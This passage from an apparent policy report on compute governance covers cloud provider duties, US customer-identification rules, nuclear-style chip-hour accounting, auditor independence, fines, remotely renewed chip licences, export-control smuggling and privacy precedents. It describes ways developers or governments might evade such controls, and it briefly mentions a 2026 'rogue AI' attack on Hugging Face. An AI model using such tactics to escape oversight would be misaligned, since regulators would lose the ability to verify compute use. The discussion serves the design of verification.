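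Record-keeping is the easiest role, since providers already collect most of the data for billing. Customers can fake names, addresses and locations, but would find it very hard to alter the record of which chips they rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only certain events, such as very large training runs, and hold most of the rest until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for it.

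In the third role, verifying, a provider checks who a customer is, what type of job it is running and how much compute the job takes. It could compare the results with the customer's declaration and investigate any mismatch. Providers can't currently check finer details, such as which data a customer trained a model on, without looking at the customer's code or data, which their contracts generally forbid. Secure enclaves might eventually let a customer prove such details without revealing anything else.

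The fourth role is enforcing the rules. A provider can close an account, or withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government. Blocking a particular model is much harder, again because the provider can't see what the customer is running.

A customer could try to avoid all this by dividing a training run among several providers, just as bank customers break up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. If the developer changed provider every 30 days, each would see only a third of the total. They therefore recommend recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because using 60,000 chips stands out even if it lasts only a month. Providers would also need a common record format so that a regulator could combine their figures.

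These roles work less well when a company owns its chips, because the company would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues would still apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, so Google could not avoid them by describing Google DeepMind's work as internal.

### The US proposals for customer identity checks

The US government's first attempt to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers was a response to hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules on verifying the identity of foreigners who opened accounts (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

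The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. It would have required every US provider of rented computing infrastructure to have a "customer identification program", and would have let the department restrict malicious customers' access. BIS, the department's export control office, compared the programme to know-your-customer rules in other industries. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to a copy from that month summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110.

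The proposal was too broad because it covered all foreign customers, however little they rented, and too narrow because it left out Americans, who can also train dangerous models. Critics said it would do little against hackers while invading privacy and making US providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues would check only customers with access to frontier-scale compute, wherever they come from. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, took roughly this approach. According to Legiplex, a legislation tracker, it would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill.

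A narrower check took effect under US export law on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires data centres using advanced chips to get a licence before providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting compute in third countries.

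To know whether it needs a licence, a provider has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, though the rule does not create a general register of customers. Identifying an owner who is hiding can be difficult. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on their riskiest clients, and Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, because so few customers rent on this scale.

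### How nuclear inspectors balance their books

Compute accounting has a close precedent in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each facility keeps accounts for one or more defined areas, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

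Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to decide whether someone took the material or the measurements were slightly wrong.

That decision depends on how the plant handles the material. A power reactor uses fuel in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them and expect the count to match the records. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at such plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the error is about 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

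In 2003, Japan disclosed that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977. Officials later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody showed that any had been stolen. Because accounts alone can't show whether missing material was stolen, inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits.

### A monthly balance for 10,000 chips

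A compute account has two parts. Auditors can count the chips as they would count fuel assemblies, and there should be no difference between the register and the room. They then compare the hours those chips could have worked with the hours the company has declared:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours in the period − declared chip-hours

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and submits this account for a 30-day month:

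| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training and experiments | 3,100,000 |
| Declared customer service | 3,000,000 |
| Declared repairs and idle time | 700,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **400,000** |

The gap is 5.6% of the total, equivalent to 556 chips running all month. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% utilisation, the missing hours could have produced:

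400,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is only about 6% of the EU's threshold, but nearly six times the threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. If the same gap appeared every month, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year and a half. A cautious auditor would also consider the worst case, in which the company used the missing hours to run 8-bit computations at 60% utilisation. That could have produced three times as many FLOP, and the company could reach 10^25 in six months.

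There may be an innocent explanation, such as repairs that engineers forgot to log or a job that crashed overnight and left its chips idle. The auditor could ask for the site's power readings, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

### How large a gap to tolerate

An auditor first needs to know how much the gaps in honest accounts vary, and might learn this from a few months of closely supervised operation at several sites. Suppose these gaps average zero, with a standard deviation of 1% of the available chip-hours. If the auditor investigates any gap larger than 1.65 standard deviations, about 5% of honest accounts will cause a false alarm. Hidden use would have to reach 3.3 standard deviations, or 3.3% of the available chip-hours, to have a 95% chance of triggering an investigation.

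| | 10,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours in a month | 7.2 million | 720 million |
| Standard deviation (1%) | 72,000 | 7.2 million |
| Gap that triggers an investigation | 119,000 | 11.9 million |
| Hidden use with a 95% chance of detection | 238,000 | 23.8 million |
| The same hidden use in FLOP | 3.4 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

The gap of 400,000 chip-hours is well above the limit for the smaller company. But the larger company, which has fewer chips than OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, could hide a training run above the EU's threshold within one month's normal error. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem. To reliably detect a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.3%.

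That may be achievable, since clocks and billing software measure hours far more precisely than anyone can measure plutonium in a pipe. Idle time and repairs would probably cause most of the error. The auditor could also balance each cluster's account separately, as the IAEA does with the parts of a plant. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be obvious there, because it would take 96% of a 10,000-chip cluster's hours for a month. Small experiments spread over many clusters would be harder to spot.

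Adding up several months helps auditors catch slow, steady cheating. A company that hid 100,000 chip-hours a month at the smaller site would stay below the monthly limit. After a year it would have hidden 1.2 million, well above the annual limit of about 410,000. The annual limit is much less than twelve times the monthly one because random errors partly cancel out. Adding up months doesn't work if the errors all go in one direction, for example because the software always undercounts repairs.

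### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Compute auditors depend much more than nuclear inspectors do on records made at the time. Inspectors can reweigh uranium if the first reading looks wrong, but a chip-hour can't be measured after it has passed, and the chip looks the same whether it spent the hour training a model or doing nothing.

A compute account can also balance and still be false. A company that trained a secret model could declare the chip-hours as customer service, and none would be missing from the account. Nuclear inspectors face less of this problem because they can test whether a container's contents match its label. A compute auditor would have to select some declared jobs and check them against logs, power readings or the customer's own bill. If false labels covered 5% of a company's chip-hours, 59 random checks, weighted towards larger jobs, would have a 95%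 chance of including at least one falsely labelled job. The auditor would still have to recognise that the label was false.

The amount of compute that can go unaccounted for would have to shrink as algorithms improved. The IAEA, by contrast, can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold because the physics of a bomb does not change.

Timing is also a problem. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. Monthly compute balances would suit a small cluster, but 50,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in six days. For the largest sites, an auditor would need figures every few days or a declaration before each run.

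The comparison with uranium therefore supports keeping a register of chips and checking it on site, but it supports less strongly the idea that balancing chip-hours would show how a company had used its chips.

### What reporting without audits has delivered

California's SB 53 offers some evidence on self-reporting, although it requires safety documents and incident reports, not compute accounts. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

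The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the state had no systematic way to check any of this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even an honest company can also leave out an incident that the law does not require it to report. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

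*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that makes companies disclose evidence about risks and gives government bodies a basis for checking it. But it also says California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. So after a year, the law had produced disclosures, but much of the verification still had to be done.

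### Who should do the auditing

California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for independence. The governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A company that volunteers for an SB 813 audit can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case. Illinois, by contrast, requires an independent audit every year.

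Auditors can't easily be independent of a company whose help they need. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI provided free, Stan reports. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A less cooperative company could have made the work unaffordable, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. Compute audits should have less of this problem, because checking bills and counting chips requires little use of the company's models.

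How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many of these auditors falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut pollution. A compute regulator could copy all three changes, although random assignment would be less effective if only two or three firms were qualified to do the audits.

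The shortage of experts creates conflicts of interest. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. In a small field, some people will inevitably move between companies, auditors and regulators, but drafters could require a waiting period before auditors take jobs with companies they have audited.

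Another option is to put evaluators inside the companies. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would do this at major AI developers (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz sums up the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. Evaluators working on site can talk to engineers and see which projects the engineers care about, which gives them a better chance of noticing that a computing job labelled "customer service" is really research.

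Embedded evaluators risk coming to see things as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and generally limits them to seven years at one site. A shorter limit would make sense in AI, where companies change much faster.

A regulator could also audit companies itself. Its inspectors would not depend on the company for fees, and the law could let them enter sites and demand documents. But the regulator would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and the DEA's record shows that a regulator with strong powers can still be slow to use them. Stan notes that the EU has tried to address the staffing problem by appointing a panel of 60 independent experts. A workable division might be for independent auditors to check routine balances, embedded evaluators to check how companies label their work, and the regulator to repeat a random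 sample of both kinds of check.

### The gap in SB 27's timetable

According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27's monthly reports would show how a company divides its compute, describe what its models can do, and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. An auditor could compare the surveys with the compute account. If employees said that AI agents were doing most of their research but the account showed very little internal inference, one of the two would probably be wrong.

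White says independent evaluators would verify these reports. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification would not be compulsory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap on research compute takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the reports itself. If a company's compute grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it would increase more than fivefold before anyone had to check the company's figures.

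Some delay may be justified, because California may not certify its first verifiers until January 2028 and auditors will need time to learn the work. But 18 months is a long time to leave a cap on research unchecked. The legislature could let the Office of Emergency Services inspect records from the first day of the cap. It could also require companies to keep their job logs and bills from April 2027, so that the first verifiers could check the earlier reports.

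## Enforcing the licence when users can go elsewhere

An audit that finds a violation will change what a company does only if a penalty follows. A government could fine the company, cut off its rented compute, refuse it new chips or disable its existing ones. The main objection is that developers can escape these penalties by moving abroad or getting compute the regulator does not control.

### Fines and court orders

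SB 27 would let California's attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation, along with a fine for each day it continued. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to Lifland and colleagues. The bill leaves the percentage blank and includes no criminal penalties. A daily fine is still tougher than the penalty in SB 53, whose maximum legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

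The missing percentage matters a great deal. To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to satisfy this condition:

fine > benefit of the violation / probability of a penalty

Suppose a company gains $5 million a day by exceeding the research cap and thinks it has a 50% chance of being penalised. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $10 million a day. A $1 million fine would be too small, but a daily fine of 0.1% of annual revenue would be enough for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, which would owe $20 million a day. If the company put its chance of a penalty at only 5%, the fine would have to exceed $100 million a day. This is a real concern before October 2028, because independent verification of SB 27's compute reports would not be compulsory until then.

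Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would also make executives and directors personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. That might deter people at a company rich enough to ignore fines. But fines and prison sentences require a court that can reach the offender. The large American developers have offices, staff and customers in California, while a foreign developer that gives its model away may have none of these.

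### Withdrawing rented compute and new chips

A regulator could order compute providers to suspend a company's account or reduce the number of chips it may rent. Ansari rates this as possible today, because providers already suspend customers for other reasons. The sanction would affect OpenAI and Anthropic almost immediately, since they own very little of their hardware. It would not work on Google, which runs its own data centres, and a smaller customer might find a provider in another country.

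Suspending an account would also cut off everyone who uses the developer's products. A regulator might hesitate to cut off a hospital or a bank, so a threat to reduce the developer's research compute would probably be more credible.

Refusing to let a company buy new chips takes longer to work. At the rate OpenAI's capacity grew in 2024 and 2025, a company denied new chips for a year would have about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. Export controls apply the same sanction to whole countries. Keep the Future Human proposes an international agreement whose members would restrict chip exports to non-members and could receive technical help in managing their own AI systems.

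### Chips that need a renewed licence

The severest sanction would work through the chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe an "operating licence", a signed digital message that a chip needs to keep working. With some details from a related circuit design that Ansari summarises, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. The processor stores a public key, which lets it check the authority's signature but not forge one.
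2. Before the current licence expires, the processor generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. If the owner still meets the licence conditions, the authority signs a new licence that includes the number and an expiry date.
4. The processor checks the signature and the number. Because the number changes each time, an old licence will not work.
5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the processor stops the chip or restricts what it can do.

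The scheme relies on withholding a renewal because the chip's owner controls its internet connection and could block an order to stop.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Suppose the authority decides, the day after issuing a licence, not to renew it, and the company has 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation. The company could still perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP under a 90-day licence, enough to cross the EU's threshold, compared with about 10^24 under a seven-day licence.

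Aguirre's version would license an amount of use, measured in time, operations or tokens. Any cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". Each request for more compute would include data on the cluster's activity. If each permission covered 10^22 FLOP, a cluster of this size would need a new one about every seven hours at 40% utilisation. Small allowances would let the governor stop a dangerous model quickly, but a fault in the governor's own systems could also halt harmless work within hours. Keep the Future Human suggests that the governor could be the chip seller or a group of parties, with a set number of them required to sign each permission.

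An expired licence doesn't have to disable a chip completely. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would reduce the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest "baseline rules" that would always allow small clusters and approved programs to run. These rules would limit the authority's power over chip owners and ease the fear of remote shut-off. But the authority might be unable to correct a mistake in the rules later, or to withdraw approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous.

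### Which parts of the mechanism exist

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Secret keys built into the chip, and checks that its basic software is genuine | On sale in Nvidia's H100 |
| Features that the manufacturer unlocks remotely | Intel and IBM have sold these for data-centre processors |
| Remote locking | Apple uses it for lost and stolen devices |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security designs could provide a starting point |
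| Enclosure that resists attacks by governments | Could take several years to develop |
| Reliable on-chip counters | No working prototype |

Aguirre can therefore reasonably say that the hardware for a first version exists, even though Sastry and colleagues called this kind of remote enforcement highly speculative. A compute licence may have to withstand a company or government with thousands of chips and its own laboratory, whereas a phone lock has to stop a thief with one phone. The existing parts would work best with owners willing to cooperate.

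Once the technology was ready, it could spread quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, then after one year licensed chips would make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and after two years 84%. This is faster than the four years Ansari cites for widespread deployment. But the older chips would still work without a licence, and there would be more than enough of them for training runs of today's size.

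### How much compute gets past US export controls

US restrictions on selling AI chips to China provide the best evidence on whether a government can control compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower figure does not rely on guesses about undetected smuggling.

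Trade data and online listings also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

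The US has begun to prosecute large cases. In March 2026, the authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Days later they arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes. For comparison, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost roughly $20 billion at 2025 prices.

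These figures show that export controls have not kept China from training large models. If all the smuggled chips in the median estimate were in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days at 40% utilisation. The controls may still have limited China's total computing power. The same estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. Other factors affect how many chips Chinese companies buy, so this comparison can't show how much the controls reduced China's total.

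A domestic licence should be easier to enforce than US export controls, which target buyers in a country whose government doesn't want to help. A domestic regulator can inspect a data centre and take its owner to court, but it still needs to know who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs customer identity checks, or something similar, even to enforce its existing restrictions.

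### Chips made outside US control

Smuggling would matter less if China could make enough advanced chips itself. Ansari found conflicting assessments of how close it is to doing so. Some describe Chinese manufacturers as generations behind in important equipment, while others report chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits how many finished chips Chinese companies can assemble, but production is likely to grow in 2027 and 2028.

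Strict controls may speed this up. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very tight export restrictions push the rival country to develop its own technology, while loose ones allow smuggling to continue. Refusing new chips can therefore become a less effective sanction if a government uses it too heavily.

The same problem limits hardware licences. A country with its own chip factories could join an international scheme and later start making chips without the licensing mechanism. Building up a useful number would take time, which would give other countries some warning.

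### Training across many sites

Large training runs have usually needed thousands of chips close together, which makes them easier to find, but that may be changing. Ansari reported in April 2026 that startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. He also cited research showing that large training runs can now work over connections about a hundred times slower than they used to need.

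Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the EU's threshold but six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Distributed training is therefore already a problem for a very strict scheme, but not yet for one aimed at frontier models. Nobody knows whether distributed training can keep up with training in a single large data centre.

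The critic Milton Mueller goes further, arguing that AI compute is just distributed computing, so a government would need complete control of the world's computing infrastructure to govern it. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and thinks frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. But spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A developer who needed 100,000 chips would still have to buy or rent them, so sales and billing records might reveal a project that satellites missed.

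### Home computers and open-weight models

Consumer hardware is far too slow to train a frontier model but fast enough to run a small one. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's peak speed would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But generating 1,000 tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model takes only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same computer could perform in two seconds even at 10% utilisation.

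Training is also getting cheaper. Keep the Future Human cites research showing that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. If that continues and better algorithms keep halving the compute required every nine months, the cost of training a model with a given ability will fall tenfold every 1.8 years. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in a little over five years, which most universities and many small businesses could afford.

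Most people don't need to train a model, because they can download an open-weight one. Ansari cites research finding that developers can now produce open-weight models that reason well with a fraction of the compute their predecessors needed. He also cites Cheung's assessment that Chinese models have become competitive with leading American ones within months of their release.

A gap of only months would leave a national licensing scheme little time. If US law delayed every new American model by six months while Chinese developers continued at their present pace, those developers could publish the weights of a model about as good as the best American one on sale. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its weights are published. Slowing the leading closed models might also slow open-weight developers, who may learn some of their methods from them, but it is hard to say by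 how much.

### Enforcement that only raises the cost

Supporters of compute licensing generally accept that some people will escape it. Petrie and colleagues expect that even well-designed hardware could govern only the projects that use the most compute, because motivated groups will always find some chips outside the system. They would rely on intelligence agencies, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers to find the rest.

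A rule can still be useful if it makes violations slower and more expensive. The crackdown on methamphetamine ingredients set that market back by months, and advanced chips are much harder to replace than those ingredients. Delay is most useful when a government has a plan for the extra time, such as fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

The largest users are also few and hard to hide. A developer secretly matching OpenAI's 2025 capacity would need 1.9 gigawatts of power, about 190 times as much as the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect. It would also need suppliers and hundreds of employees to cooperate, and any of them might report it. Large companies have more to lose than small groups because courts can reach their executives, customers and assets.

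These replies are convincing for frontier training but much less so for running finished models, which takes far fewer chips.

### Tamper evidence instead of tamper-proof chips

Nobody knows how to build a tamper-proof chip, one that its owner can never alter. But a licensing scheme may only need tamper-evident chips, which would show an inspector that an attack took place, like a broken seal on a container of uranium.

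Ansari argues that the right standard depends on the attacker. A company avoiding the cost of compliance would probably look for weaknesses in software, which signed software and other existing protections can address in principle. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack a few chips, so the protection has to make such an attack more expensive than complying. The scheme needs to leave evidence that inspectors can find if the attacker is a government, which could defeat single chips but not thousands.

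Evidence of tampering can be enough. Suppose a government secretly alters 1,000 chips in a licensed cluster of 100,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors chose 299 chips at random every three months, each inspection would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would therefore probably catch the government long before the run finished, provided they could recognise the damage.

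Random checks would not help if someone had put the same flaw into every chip at the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring production and taking sample chips apart to compare them with the published design. In the meantime, data centres could use ordinary locks, seals, sensors and cameras.

Speed of detection also affects whether countries would keep to an agreement. Petrie and colleagues present a simple model in which a country may break the agreement to try to win an AI race. They find that the agreement is stable under roughly these conditions: cheating offers no more than a 75% chance of winning, uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and victory is no more than 1.5 times as valuable as the existing balance of power. Treating defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing gives a rough check:

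value of cheating ≈ 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9 ≈ 1.01

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so these figures are close to the break-even point. If faster detection reduced the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68. But governments may judge the risks very differently. A government that saw almost no danger in AI, or believed victory would be worth five times as much as the present balance, would still have a reason to cheat.

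### When partial enforcement is enough

Partial enforcement works reasonably well for finding models that need testing. Most frontier developers are large companies that want to sell their products openly, so they have good reasons to comply. The regulator would miss some foreign and open-weight models. It could test those after release, but by then it could no longer prevent people from using them.

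How much a cap slows AI development depends partly on who escapes it. A capped company with 40 units of research compute that secretly used another two elsewhere would gain only 5%, so the cap would keep most of its effect. But if a competitor a few months behind escaped the cap entirely, it could soon take the lead. A national cap could therefore delay development by a few months, but a slowdown lasting years would require an agreement that covered the other leading developers, including those in China.

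Partial enforcement is weakest against misuse, because one person with a downloaded model can do harm without renting any compute. It could still make large attacks harder, since running thousands of copies of a model takes many chips. Even a perfect hardware licence would have limits against misuse. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used to search software for security flaws cannot detect whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

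A permanent ban on superintelligence would need the strictest enforcement of all. If its supporters are right that a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic, catching 95% of violations would not be enough.

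## Protecting privacy and limiting the power of whoever holds the meter

To enforce compute licences, a regulator needs information about how companies use their computers and the power to stop them. A government could misuse the information to investigate people for unrelated reasons, or misuse the power by withholding a licence from a company it dislikes. Electricity meters have already led to court cases about misuse of records, and the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 raised similar fears about licences.

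### What each reading reveals

| Reading | What it can reveal | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's monthly total | How large the site is and how fast it is growing | The owner |
| A customer's chip-hours | How much a developer spends, and when it starts a large project | The developer |
| The pattern of one job | Whether the chips are training or running a model, and sometimes the type of model | The developer |
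| A user's queries | Health problems, legal disputes, business plans or political views | The user |

Data-centre totals, chip-hours and job patterns mostly expose trade secrets. Even one total can reveal a lot to someone who knows other facts about the model. For example, a competitor who knew a model's parameter count could use its total training compute to estimate how many tokens it was trained on.

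Queries are more sensitive than training runs because they come from individuals. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. A compute meter only has to count tokens, whereas filters that look for misuse have to process the words of each query. A scheme meant to prevent misuse therefore threatens privacy more than one meant to slow AI development.

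### Smart meters and the Fourth Amendment

The Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) is the closest US precedent on metering and privacy. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. It replaced meters that gave one reading a month with smart meters that gave about 2,900, one every 15 minutes. The city kept the data for up to three years, and residents couldn't opt out. A residents' group objected that the readings showed when people were at home, asleep or eating. They could also show which appliances people owned, since a refrigerator draws power in a different pattern from a television.

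The court agreed that collecting this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It relied on a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal camera at it. Naperville argued that residents had given up their privacy by sharing the data with the utility. The court disagreed, because the utility was part of the city and people have no real choice about having electricity at home.

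But the court held that the search was reasonable. Utility staff, not police, collected the data, and nobody had to enter a home. Using a lot of electricity wasn't a crime, and the city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. Smart meters also had substantial benefits, such as faster repairs after power cuts and cheaper electricity at quiet times. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, notes that collecting the data may no longer count as a search once smart meters are in general public use.

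A data centre would get less protection than a home, but some of the court's reasons for allowing the meters would not apply to compute. Exceeding a compute licence would be an offence, so a reading could itself be evidence against the company. Compute monitoring can also be far more detailed. Rahman and Tajdari tested software meant to recognise AI training, which used nine sensor readings a second, or 8,100 in the 15 minutes between two meter readings in Naperville.

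In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the rule gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A compute law could give providers that chance before they hand over customer records.

### Electricity records that reached the police

Naperville had promised to keep its data from the police. SMUD, the public electricity utility in Sacramento, California, gave police data on customers in entire zip codes to help them look for people growing cannabis. The arrangement lasted more than a decade and covered thousands of residents, according to EFF, the digital rights group that represented the people who sued.

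EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* says the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines on property owners in two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent. It alleges that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of the utility's lists before passing it on. Plaintiff Alfonso Nguyen says sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. On the second visit, they told him he used too much electricity and accused him of growing cannabis, which he had never done.

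The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police zip-code lists when there was no ongoing investigation. The utility had been answering regular requests on a form it had written, which was preprinted with the words "ongoing investigation". The court found that the practice violated a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. It rejected the claim under the California constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief.

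The residents won because California had a specific privacy law, and they still waited more than three years for the judgment. A compute law would need similar protection from the start. It could require officials to name the investigation and the customer they suspect, which would prevent them from searching a provider's entire customer list for unusual chip use.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

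A government can also lose access to data by collecting it too hastily. In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) decided to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose computers use a lot of electricity. It used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) describes what happened next:

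- **24 January:** The EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency approval, which it received within days.
- **22 February:** The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, a day before the first replies were due.
- **23 February:** A judge barred the EIA from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond, and ordered it not to share data it had already received.
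- **1 March:** The EIA agreed to destroy the data and to hold a public consultation before any similar survey.

The industry group also complained that some questions asked for proprietary information, according to Utility Dive. But the lawsuit mainly concerned the emergency procedure, and the parties settled before a court ruled on the questions themselves. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies can block a compute meter on privacy grounds, though it does show that they can easily block one if the agency takes procedural shortcuts.

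The EIA has been more careful with data centres. It started with voluntary pilot surveys in 2026 and told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey after public consultation (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of about 1,400 data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of California's, and a site of that size could hold about 1,000 H100-equivalents. The EIA would publish only combined figures. Its notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer.

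### Collecting less, deleting sooner or asking only yes or no

The simplest way to protect privacy is to collect or publish only large totals. This works well with 1,400 data centres but not with a handful of frontier developers. Suppose three developers used a total of 900 million chip-hours, and the regulator published only that figure. A developer that had used 300 million would know that its two competitors had together used 600 million. Totals for long periods also hide more from the regulator. An annual figure could not show whether a company had spread its work over the year or done one large training run in March.

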